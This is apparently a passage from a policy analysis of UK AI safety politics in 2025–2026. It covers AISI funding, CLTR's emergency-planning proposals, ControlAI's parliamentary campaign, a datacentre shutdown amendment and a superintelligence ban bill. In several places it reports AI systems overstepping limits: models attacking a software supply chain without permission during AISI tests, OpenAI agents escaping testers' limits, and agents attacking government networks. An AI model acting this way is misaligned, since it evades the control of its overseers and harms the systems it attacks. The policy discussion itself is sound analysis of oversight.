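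AISI also had a financial link to OpenAI, whose models it was testing. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, but a donor can still influence an institute without choosing its grants. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also connected the donations to questions about digital sovereignty, or how far a country depends on foreign technology companies.

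The field is small enough for roles to overlap. Bengio sits on AISI's advisory board, and AISI lists him among the experts guiding the Alignment Project, which gave his non-profit a grant. Given the outside review, this does not mean that he influenced the award. But researchers in this field who criticised AISI would often be criticising a funder, a collaborator or a former colleague.

There is little direct evidence that such ties silenced anyone. AISI published unflattering findings about companies that funded its grants. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's donation, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done something similar during an AISI test. Ada and Full Fact, which had criticised the renaming, were not among the 20 recipients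 of societal grants. The organisations focused on catastrophic risks said little about the renaming, but they had also lost less, which is a simpler explanation for their silence than fear for their funding.

Grant conditions probably influenced what researchers studied more than what they dared to say. An academic who needed £200,000 had good reason to propose a project on fraud or safeguards and none to propose one on bias. AISI could report that a model was dangerous but could not stop a company from releasing it. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

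## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and planning for AI emergencies

Ministers had few legal means of acting on a warning from AISI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks, addressed this weakness in *Preparing for AI security incidents: Improving emergency preparedness with the UK AI bill and beyond*. It published the report on 30 September 2025, during the Labour Party's annual conference. CLTR accepted ministers' stated emphasis on security and argued that they were not ready for a security emergency.

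### Incidents, gaps and powers

Tommy Shaffer Shane, CLTR's director of AI policy, wrote the report. According to TIME, he had in mind disasters such as the disruption of critical infrastructure or an AI-assisted terrorist attack, and thought they were becoming more likely as AI became more capable.

He found two main gaps in the country's preparations. Officials would have to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago for other purposes, and he told TIME that they might pull those levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The government also depended on AI companies' voluntary commitments, which the report calls "imperfect and fragile", as quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

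CLTR proposed a framework with four objectives, taking the government's approach to biological security as its model:

- Anticipation: the government obtains information about threats from frontier AI, so that officials can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
- Prevention: government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the risk.
- Preparation: officials regularly test how ready the whole country is, with leading AI companies taking part.
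- Response: the government has the legal power to order fast action from AI companies during an acute incident.

The report contains 34 proposals, many of them meant for the AI bill that ministers had promised and delayed. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the government. In an emergency, the government could demand information from them, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR also wanted a national AI Security Strategy, like the existing Biological Security Strategy, so that someone would be accountable for the whole plan. It cited the COVID-19 pandemic as a lesson in preparing for unlikely events with very large effects.

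### A blackout, from first warning to response

Shaffer Shane worried about incidents like the following invented case. A criminal group uses an American company's frontier model, through ordinary paid accounts, to attack a British electricity distributor. Weeks earlier, the company's security staff had noticed several accounts asking about the distributor's control software and closed them. If the company has made only voluntary commitments, it can keep this to itself, perhaps because it believes the problem is over. A duty to report serious incidents would get the warning to officials in time to alert the distributor, but only if the law counted a foiled attempt as serious.

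The group opens new accounts and cuts off power to part of a city. The distributor calls the National Cyber Security Centre, which leads the country's defence against cyber threats. The centre often deals with serious incidents. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, notes that it classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review as nationally significant. Its staff can help the distributor's engineers remove the attackers, but they also need to know what the model did for the group and whether other accounts are using it against other distributors. Only the AI company can tell them. At present they can only request this information, but CLTR's proposals would let them require it.

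Officials then want the company to suspend the model until it has repaired the safeguards. The company might well agree, to avoid being blamed for prolonging a blackout, but it might refuse because hospitals and thousands of businesses use the same model. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, but officials would have to write rules for AI during the blackout. CLTR's proposed emergency power would establish in advance who makes the decision. Joint exercises would let both sides find out what a suspension would disrupt.

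The power would work less well in some versions of this story. Restricting access in Britain would not stop attackers abroad, so the order would have to change an American company's service worldwide, and Britain might struggle to enforce it. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, made the related point that powers to switch off datacentres do not reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. Civo sells a domestic alternative. If the group had used an openly released model, there would be no access to restrict, and the distributor's defences would matter far more than anything in the AI bill.

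The distributor may also run its network with AI. In January 2026, PauseAI UK sent written evidence to Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services. The group complained that the bill did not require operators to have, before a crisis began, the technical means to disable an autonomous system or a fallback for running without one. An operator might therefore leave a compromised system on to avoid a blackout. CLTR's exercises could expose this weakness, but the fallback would still need funding.

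### What CLTR had asked for before

CLTR did not pick up the language of resilience from Labour ministers. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had co-signed *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a submission to an earlier government's consultation that drew on the experience of Covid-19. In August 2023, CLTR and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues. The demands changed more than the vocabulary did:

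| Subject | August 2023 | 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Collect and analyse them systematically | Build a reporting system, starting with the government's own use of AI | Require companies to report serious incidents |
| Information about models | Share it with government, perhaps through a central register | Require companies to report large training runs | Secure information about threats, with emergency powers to demand it |
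| Rules for developers | Explore licensing, registration and liability | Turn government best practice into legal requirements | Proportionate risk management |
| Crisis powers | Not among the main recommendations | Not among the main recommendations | Direct companies and restrict access to models |

The emergency powers are the clearest addition. Incident reporting was an older proposal, but the 2025 report narrowed its scope. In *AI incident reporting* (2024), Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents in news reports since 2014 and compared the system he wanted to those in aviation and medicine. He wanted DSIT to know about biased models, people wrongly losing benefits, wrongly assessed exams and harm from AI companions, as well as misuse of AI for biological weapons. The 2025 report is about security incidents, which excludes cases such as a person losing benefits because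 of a faulty algorithm. This scope is close to the one Peter Kyle had set for AISI in February.

CLTR had also lowered its expectations for rules on the models themselves. In early 2024, *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, by Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson, called for faster legislation on the most capable systems and a legal right for AISI to examine them. It warned that voluntary agreements could break down and leave the government too deferential to industry to challenge it. Eighteen months later, Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness meant "accepting that you're not going to have those types of interventions", and that dangerous models would be in wider use "than you would ideally want".

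This was a prediction about politics, and he plainly did not like it. CLTR still supported regulation. In March 2026 it listed support for frontier AI regulation among its current work, and in February it had published a report on how the government could govern the risk of losing control of AI. It had adapted by adding a demand that it thought ministers might accept, which it designed to be useful even if they never regulated the models.

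### Access to officials

CLTR seems to have published no reply to the Action Plan, but it had less need of public statements than most organisations because it had been advising the government on AI regulation since late 2022. By early 2024 Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, was spending one day a week on secondment to the DSIT teams responsible for AI regulation. In January 2024, CLTR and DSIT brought together outside experts, including people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, to advise the technology secretary. Shaffer Shane had also worked at DSIT, where, according to CNAS's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, he led a team running a £10 million programme to analyse disinformation that affected national security.

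This gave CLTR a good idea of what officials could use, but not much control over what ministers did. Whittlestone was working in the department when she and her colleagues complained that the government was moving too slowly, and the law they wanted had still not appeared when Shaffer Shane wrote his report.

### The case for planning

CLTR's focus on emergency planning let the government keep its priorities, including growth and good relations with Washington, where the EU's rules on AI models were unpopular. A minister who disliked AI regulation could still want a plan for a blackout. The approach also avoided some long arguments, such as whether superintelligence is possible. People who disagree about that can agree that officials should know whom to call when an AI system attacks the electricity network.

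Other researchers were making similar proposals. Two months before CLTR's report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency response protocols for AI that escapes human control. Chatham House, the international affairs think tank, recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance, because leaders in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. It notes that such documents can sit in government offices for years until a scandal or an emergency makes them politically possible. Advocates who expect ministers to act only after a disaster therefore have good reason to prepare proposals beforehand.

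Planning is also useful if prevention fails. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Whittlestone and Shaffer Shane's warning that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". If that happened, others would still have dangerous models even if a handful of companies faced strict rules.

The government could hold the exercises and write the strategy that CLTR proposed without new legislation, but the emergency powers and the duty to report required an Act of Parliament. Although CLTR had avoided a dispute about priorities, it still needed parliamentary time, which Labour had not yet found for its own manifesto promise.

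### What planning leaves companies free to do

Under an emergency regime, a company could train and release a more dangerous model and face the government's strongest powers only after something had gone wrong. Critics of this arrangement want rules that apply earlier. In the essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges Labour's Andy Burnham to regulate the development of AI as well as its use, and argues that one regulator for the underlying models could even reduce the total burden of regulation. If the government wants models to resist attempts to break their safeguards, it can ask the few companies with the expertise to build in that resistance once, rather than have several regulators write confusing, overlapping rules for the same problem.

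The objection is strongest for irreversible harm. After a cyber attack on the power grid, engineers can restore electricity, and suspending the model used in the attack may protect other cities. If terrorists have used a model to make and release a pathogen, suspending it comes too late for the people infected, although it might prevent a second attack. CLTR based its approach on biological security, yet response powers do less against a biological attack than against a cyber attack.

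Incident rules can constrain companies if the law links the rules to what happens before release. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal for the United States, would have companies prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. After an incident, a government agency would help to change the company's safety and security procedures. CLTR's duty to report could develop in that direction, since a record of serious incidents would make it easier for ministers to justify rules on models. But ministers could also point to the duty when asked why there were no such rules. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, raises the narrower problem in *AI Security Policy* that "reporting is not response".

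### Adoption and resemblance

A minister crediting the report would be good evidence of CLTR's influence, as would a government measure as specific as the report's AI Security Strategy. No minister appears to have credited it publicly, and official statements from the following year mostly cover other subjects.

In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that DSIT's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. That sounds like CLTR's "anticipation", but he did not say when officials had added them or on whose advice. He also said that the public National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- or long-term challenge, whereas CLTR was asking for plans for an acute emergency that could unfold within hours. The government also invited views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act. This gave CLTR a chance to argue for new powers, but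 the Act covers every kind of emergency, and ministers had reasons to review it that were unrelated to AI.

Ministers were moving in the opposite direction on legislation. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, listed the government's measures for responsible AI as AISI, the assurance industry and regulation at the point of use. The King's Speech that month included a bill on regulating for growth. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords on 4 June that the bill would let businesses test new products in supervised sandboxes. The bill would help companies bring AI to market, while CLTR's report covered how to respond when AI already on the market failed.

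Backbenchers came closer to CLTR's argument. In a Commons debate on national emergencies on 2 June, also recorded on Parallel Parliament, an MP complained that Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency" and promoted an amendment for a last-resort power to shut down datacentres. CLTR had proposed a different power, to restrict access to models, and the MP could have reached the same conclusion without reading the report. It is also unclear whether the report influenced the measures on AI incidents that the government announced in October 2026, because by then ministers had real incidents to respond to.

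## ControlAI, PauseAI and the appeal to Parliament

In the June 2026 debate on national emergencies, an MP promoted the amendment for a last-resort power to shut down datacentres. The amendment came out of ControlAI's campaign in Parliament. ControlAI and PauseAI UK share CLTR's fear of catastrophe, but ministers trying to attract AI companies in 2025 were unlikely to take up a ban on superintelligence or a pause in training. Both groups therefore turned to MPs, peers and the public.

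### How ControlAI recruits politicians

ControlAI started in late 2024 without any parliamentary contacts. Its method is the subject of a study, with figures up to 5 May 2026, that lgonza (a username) and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The process has five steps:

1. Staff write to a politician they have never met and ask for a meeting.
2. They brief the politician, online or in person, on why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.
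3. They ask the politician to sign a short statement.
4. The politician supports the campaign in public, at least by letting ControlAI put their name and face on its website.
5. Some supporters then act in Parliament, by speaking in a debate, sponsoring an amendment or introducing a bill.

ControlAI reports in its *Campaign Statement* that it wrote a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to Downing Street. It says it would be honoured if an MP or peer introduced the bill.

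Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, did more than most. He signed the statement, sponsored the datacentre amendment, and then secured a debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake planned to call for binding regulation and limits on "runaway machine intelligence".

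ControlAI also encourages the public to write to politicians. About a quarter of its mailing list of more than 200,000 people is British, and these subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. On its website, the group credits such messages with part of its success, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails directly produced only five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Three staff members secured far more through meetings.

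### The wording of the statement

In the first of the statement's four sentences, ControlAI notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Of the four, this sentence is the furthest from the language of Peter Kyle, who had rejected "the doomsayers" in Munich. But it only reports what others have said, so a politician can sign it without believing that AI could kill everyone. lgonza and the co-author therefore go slightly too far in describing the text as "recognising AI extinction risk".

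The next two sentences closely resemble the government's own language. Specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, will "boost growth, innovation, and public services", which was the aim of the Action Plan. Superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ministers had put the word "security" in AISI's new name. The contrast lets an MP oppose one kind of AI without sounding hostile to the rest. It also assumes that the two kinds are easy to separate, but much of the AI that ministers wanted in offices and hospitals runs on general-purpose models, and the same model can summarise a patient's notes and look for weaknesses in a computer network.

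In the last sentence, ControlAI politely opposes government policy, saying the UK can secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation". The promise was in Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking ministers to keep their own party's commitment.

ControlAI was briefing politicians before the Action Plan appeared, so the statement is weak evidence that the group changed its argument to suit the government. It chose language that appealed to a party already promising growth, and that language became more useful when ministers turned toward security.

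The statement does not mention prohibition, ControlAI's main demand, but some politicians asked for it in their own words. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, recorded on Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer wanted the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a RUSI commentary that no country gains if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

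Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who supports the campaign, combined the security argument with one about investment. Interviewed in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she complained that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models. She said that success would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. Ministers already wanted the investment. The two aims may later conflict, because a country with its own frontier developers has more to lose from restricting them.

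### The numbers

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed the statement. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. It had between 9 and 15 full-time staff during the campaign, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament.

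About 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. That is a high rate for a request from strangers, but it covers only people who had agreed to a meeting, and MPs who dismissed the subject could decline. The rate also excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. Even if all 160 meetings had counted toward the rate, they would have produced only about 78 of the 125 signatures, so more than a third must have come another way.

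The total then seems to have stalled. Ahmed gave it as more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still had "over 125" in August. By then, however, staff had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, so ControlAI may not have updated the page. In September it published a letter making a tougher request, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed it.

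lgonza and the co-author also write that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. This looks like a mistake. If 125 is 8.9% of a group, the group has about 1,400 members, which is roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords together. The 32 signatories from Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast are therefore in the number of signatures but not in the number of people who could have signed. The 93 at Westminster were about 6.6% of its members. Adding the roughly 280 seats in the devolved legislatures gives 125 out of about 1,680, or 7.4%.

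The correction matters because the study compares ControlAI with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which had persuaded 6.8% of Britain's local councillors to sign a pledge in two months. That figure is clearly lower than the uncorrected 8.9% but slightly higher than ControlAI's true share at Westminster.

### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its work in Parliament was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They had an obvious conflict of interest and declared it. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They published their figures so that other people could criticise them. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

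Six of the eight campaigns recruited members of Parliament, as ControlAI did. The averages below are the study's totals divided by its time periods, and they count only ControlAI's supporters at Westminster.

| Campaign | What politicians did | Number | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
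| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on superintelligence | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of Conservative MPs | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
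| Results UK | Joined all-party groups | 375 | 40 years | 9 |

The other two are harder to compare. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited councillors, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters but had only modest direct contact with politicians.

ControlAI comes third in the table, which is good for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. The averages favour new campaigns, though, because the easiest supporters tend to sign first. The People's Pledge had 87 supporters, all of them MPs, whereas ControlAI had about 46 MPs after a longer period. The People's Pledge also had help that ControlAI lacked, including a wealthy Labour donor as its chair and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

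The study's claim that ControlAI had "fewer resources and fewer advantages than any comparable campaign" does not fit its own table. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament and gained between 22 and 45 supporters per person per year. ControlAI gained about 23 per person per year at Westminster, or 31 counting the devolved legislatures. Zero Hour had 75,000 registered supporters, but ControlAI also had a large mailing list.

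The argument from novelty is stronger. Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and polls already showed 61% support for an EU referendum when the People's Pledge started. According to lgonza and the co-author, when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI had to explain the problem before it could ask anyone to act.

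### Amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed a new clause, NC12, for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it. The clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would allow ministers to make regulations giving the secretary of state power to shut down datacentres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

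The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system in a datacentre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. These conditions could be met whether a person had directed the AI or it had acted on its own.

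Datacentre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up secure communications with the secretary of state, and hold regular exercises. Failing to comply would be a criminal offence, and the secretary of state could then close premises or have systems turned off. Operators could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. Ministers would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". Sobel's proposed power would be easier to enforce than the restrictions on models that CLTR had proposed, because the datacentres would be in Britain.

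Eleven MPs sponsored the clause with Sobel: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight of them are on ControlAI's list of supporters. One of the Conservatives, the former science minister George Freeman, is not on that list, so the idea had some appeal beyond the campaign.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defended NC12 as a matter of sovereignty. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, he said that Britain was "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on a threat within its borders. He added that the power would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. That is doubtful, because the clause covers an AI system only once its owner has made it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services.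 It would not cover a dangerous model being trained in private, or one that escaped during an internal test. Even with a model in wide use, ministers could act only after something had gone wrong. NC12 would be useful for stopping an attack but would do little to prevent the event ControlAI fears most.

The government did not endorse the clause. It was one of many amendments grouped for debate on 16 June, and the first speakers in Westminster Brief's transcript, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), focused more on retailers' defences, Chinese components and reliance on American cloud companies. A more modest amendment in the same group would have sent technical information about incidents involving AI to AISI within 72 hours. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three changes MPs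 voted on that day, which included neither the clause nor the reporting amendment. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government would consider how the same bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats.

### A bill to prohibit superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech arguing for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they need parliamentary time and usually the government's support.

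The bill would ban AI that could seriously damage the UK's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Breaking the ban would be a crime punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. This definition depends on what a system can do, which a developer may not know until it has trained the system. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and limiting the work that leads up to superintelligence. How strictly it does so would matter more to companies than the ban itself, since few would admit that they were about to build a system the ban covers.

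In his speech, Sobel used the language of security and sovereignty even more heavily than ControlAI did in its statement. He praised AI's benefits for science, medicine and prosperity, then described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also told MPs that "we need to take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

Three days later ControlAI published its letter to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter asks Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They had gone further than the statement required, because a ban was never in Labour's manifesto.

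The government refused to back the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Narayan later said at Labour's conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and datacentres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

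The legal part of this argument is weak. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but one that pays for its data or uses its own is free to train. The practical part, that Britain lacks large datacentres, is stronger for now. But the Action Plan was meant to bring them to Britain, so a minister who expected it to succeed could not rely on their absence for long.

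### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, while AI companies talked mainly to the government. lgonza and a co-author went through ministers' published meetings and the register of consultant lobbyists from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI across all departments, 314 of them at DSIT. By their count, industry voices outnumbered others 8.7 to 1 in DSIT's AI meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had none there and about one with a minister in any department.

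The exact ratio is hard to reproduce. At 8.7 to 1, 28 non-industry voices would imply about 244 from industry, which leaves some of the 314 meetings unexplained. Those meetings may have fitted neither category, or some of the figures may count participants rather than meetings. Either way, companies had far more access than charities and researchers.

The figure shows who met ministers, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. Companies do not all want the same thing, and a department that buys technology and is trying to attract datacentres has ordinary reasons to meet suppliers. The disclosures also leave out special advisers, informal contact, MPs' own meetings and much of the work of companies' in-house lobbyists, so industry probably had more access than they show. They understate some safety organisations' access too, since a secondment like the one CLTR's head of AI policy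 had at DSIT would not appear in a list of ministers' meetings. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that ministers' meetings and briefings for backbenchers are not directly comparable. ControlAI's total is low partly because it chose to aim its campaign at the people companies were spending less time on.

### PauseAI UK

PauseAI UK put pressure on Google DeepMind as well as the government. On 30 June 2025 its supporters staged a mock trial in protest outside the company's London offices. They accused Google of breaking a promise that it and other developers had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to be open about how they assessed their models' risks and whether outsiders such as governments took part. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information until weeks later.

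On 29 August PauseAI UK released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint. Google told TIME, which first reported the letter, that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. Both sides had a case, because people who want to know whether a model is safe need the test results when it becomes available, but the companies had not agreed to any deadline for publishing them.

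ControlAI's statement asked politicians to take a position on a kind of AI that did not yet exist, while PauseAI UK's letter asked them to object to one company's conduct on a known date, which anyone could check. PauseAI UK wants to stop the training of the most powerful models, but it based its complaint on a modest voluntary pledge, so people who would never support a pause could easily sign the letter. If a company could interpret its pledge so freely, that was also an argument for the law Labour had promised.

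The groups' methods overlap more than their reputations suggest. Browne and Baroness Kidron, who signed PauseAI UK's letter, also support ControlAI's campaign, and PauseAI UK submitted written evidence to Parliament on the same cyber security bill that Sobel tried to amend. The main difference is that PauseAI UK also organises volunteers for street protests. These can attract attention without a politician's agreement and make a company answer questions in public, but they are a poor way to get legal details right.

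### Criticisms and replies

A politician risks little by signing a statement. Backbenchers sign many letters and motions, and a Labour MP could sign ControlAI's simply to support the party's manifesto. The 32 signatories in the devolved legislatures could not vote on a bill at Westminster. lgonza and the co-author accept that it is not yet clear whether this support will turn into policy. By September 2026, it had produced two debates in the Lords, an amendment that MPs never voted on, and a bill that the government opposed.

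ControlAI's defenders can point to supporters who did more than sign, such as the eight who sponsored NC12 and the MPs and peers who publicly asked Burnham for a ban. Signatures, though easy to give, have also contributed to a law before. The Big Ask collected them on a parliamentary motion, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began. But by the end, 64% of MPs had signed the motion and about 200,000 people had written to their MPs. ControlAI had the support of about 7% of MPs after 16 months. It showed that a small team could get an unfamiliar idea onto Parliament's agenda, but it was still some way short of the support needed to force a minister to legislate.

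Another objection is that a British ban would not stop developers in California or China. Sobel and Browne accept this, so they want an international agreement, and ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws. PauseAI avoids part of the problem by asking governments to pause together. Both groups therefore depend on the US government, and Pinsent Masons thought a US bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to progress under Trump. Britain could still act first to make its diplomacy more credible, though it would give up little by doing so because the leading developers are elsewhere.

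Before the Bletchley summit, critics complained that talk of distant dangers draws attention away from present harms, and that complaint applies to both groups. Breese describes British legislators in October 2026 as still torn between distant dangers and present harms. Her examples of existing harm include negative effects on mental health and a false AI intelligence report that could have led to fighting. Neither NC12 nor the ban would help someone whose chatbot made their depression worse.

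Some of ControlAI's supporters evidently see no need to choose between addressing present harms and preventing loss of control. Kidron is best known for her work on children's safety online, and Ada had also supported a law on frontier models. ControlAI's statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which could include duties to test for discrimination or psychological harm as well as for loss of control. The bill it wrote for Sobel is much narrower. People worried about present harms therefore face the risk that a minister could pass a version of the bill, claim to have dealt with AI safety, and leave Ada's broader law for another parliament. However, there is no sign that ministers would have acted on bias sooner if ControlAI had not campaigned.

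## The return of AI safety to government policy in 2026

Ministers promised a law on frontier models in January 2025, but it never reached Parliament. They missed their spring deadline for a consultation, and in the King's Speech of May 2026 they offered a bill on regulating for growth. By that September they had still not introduced an AI bill, as the technology consultant Heaton pointed out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (2026). Peter Kyle told the Times in February 2025 that companies' voluntary agreements to submit models to AISI for testing would become mandatory, but they were still voluntary when Keir Starmer left office in July 2026.

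Andy Burnham, his successor, abolished DSIT within days of taking over and was immediately criticised for it (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, benefited from the change. He now attended Cabinet and held posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

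Little in Burnham's first week suggested that AI safety would soon return to government policy. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) listed Burnham's priorities as the cost of living, moving power to the regions and paying for social care. His most visible technology decision was to scrap a digital identity scheme.

### Agents in government systems

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the limits testers had placed on them. The Commons science committee asked Narayan about the incident in a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Three days later he told MPs that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own. By then peers were calling for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", according to ITPro.

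Breese describes later, worse reports of agents from American laboratories "acting in unpredictable ways" and attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In the Canadian case, a research firm said agents had tried to hack a government website. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he called AI companies' failure to act responsibly, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese credits his resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention.

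These incidents are hard to classify as either safety or security, the choice at issue in the February 2025 argument over AISI's purpose. An intrusion into a health agency's network is a security incident to the people who run the network, but if nobody told the AI agent to break in, it is also a small loss of control. Advocates who had worried that "security" would come to mean only hackers and terrorists now had examples in which the AI system itself was the attacker.

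Burnham responded first with diplomacy. At his first Labour conference as leader, he said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and develop a new global code for its benefits and risks.

At the same conference, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly through copyright law. The lawyer John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law, took him to mean that licensing enough material to train a model is hard and expensive. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, whom Breese also cites, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest British courts have come to deciding whether training on unlicensed work is lawful. Getty alleged that the company had copied its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain, so the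 case did not settle the question. It also shows that copyright law offers little protection against a dangerous model, since a developer can train it abroad and then make it available to British users.

### The measures of 12 October

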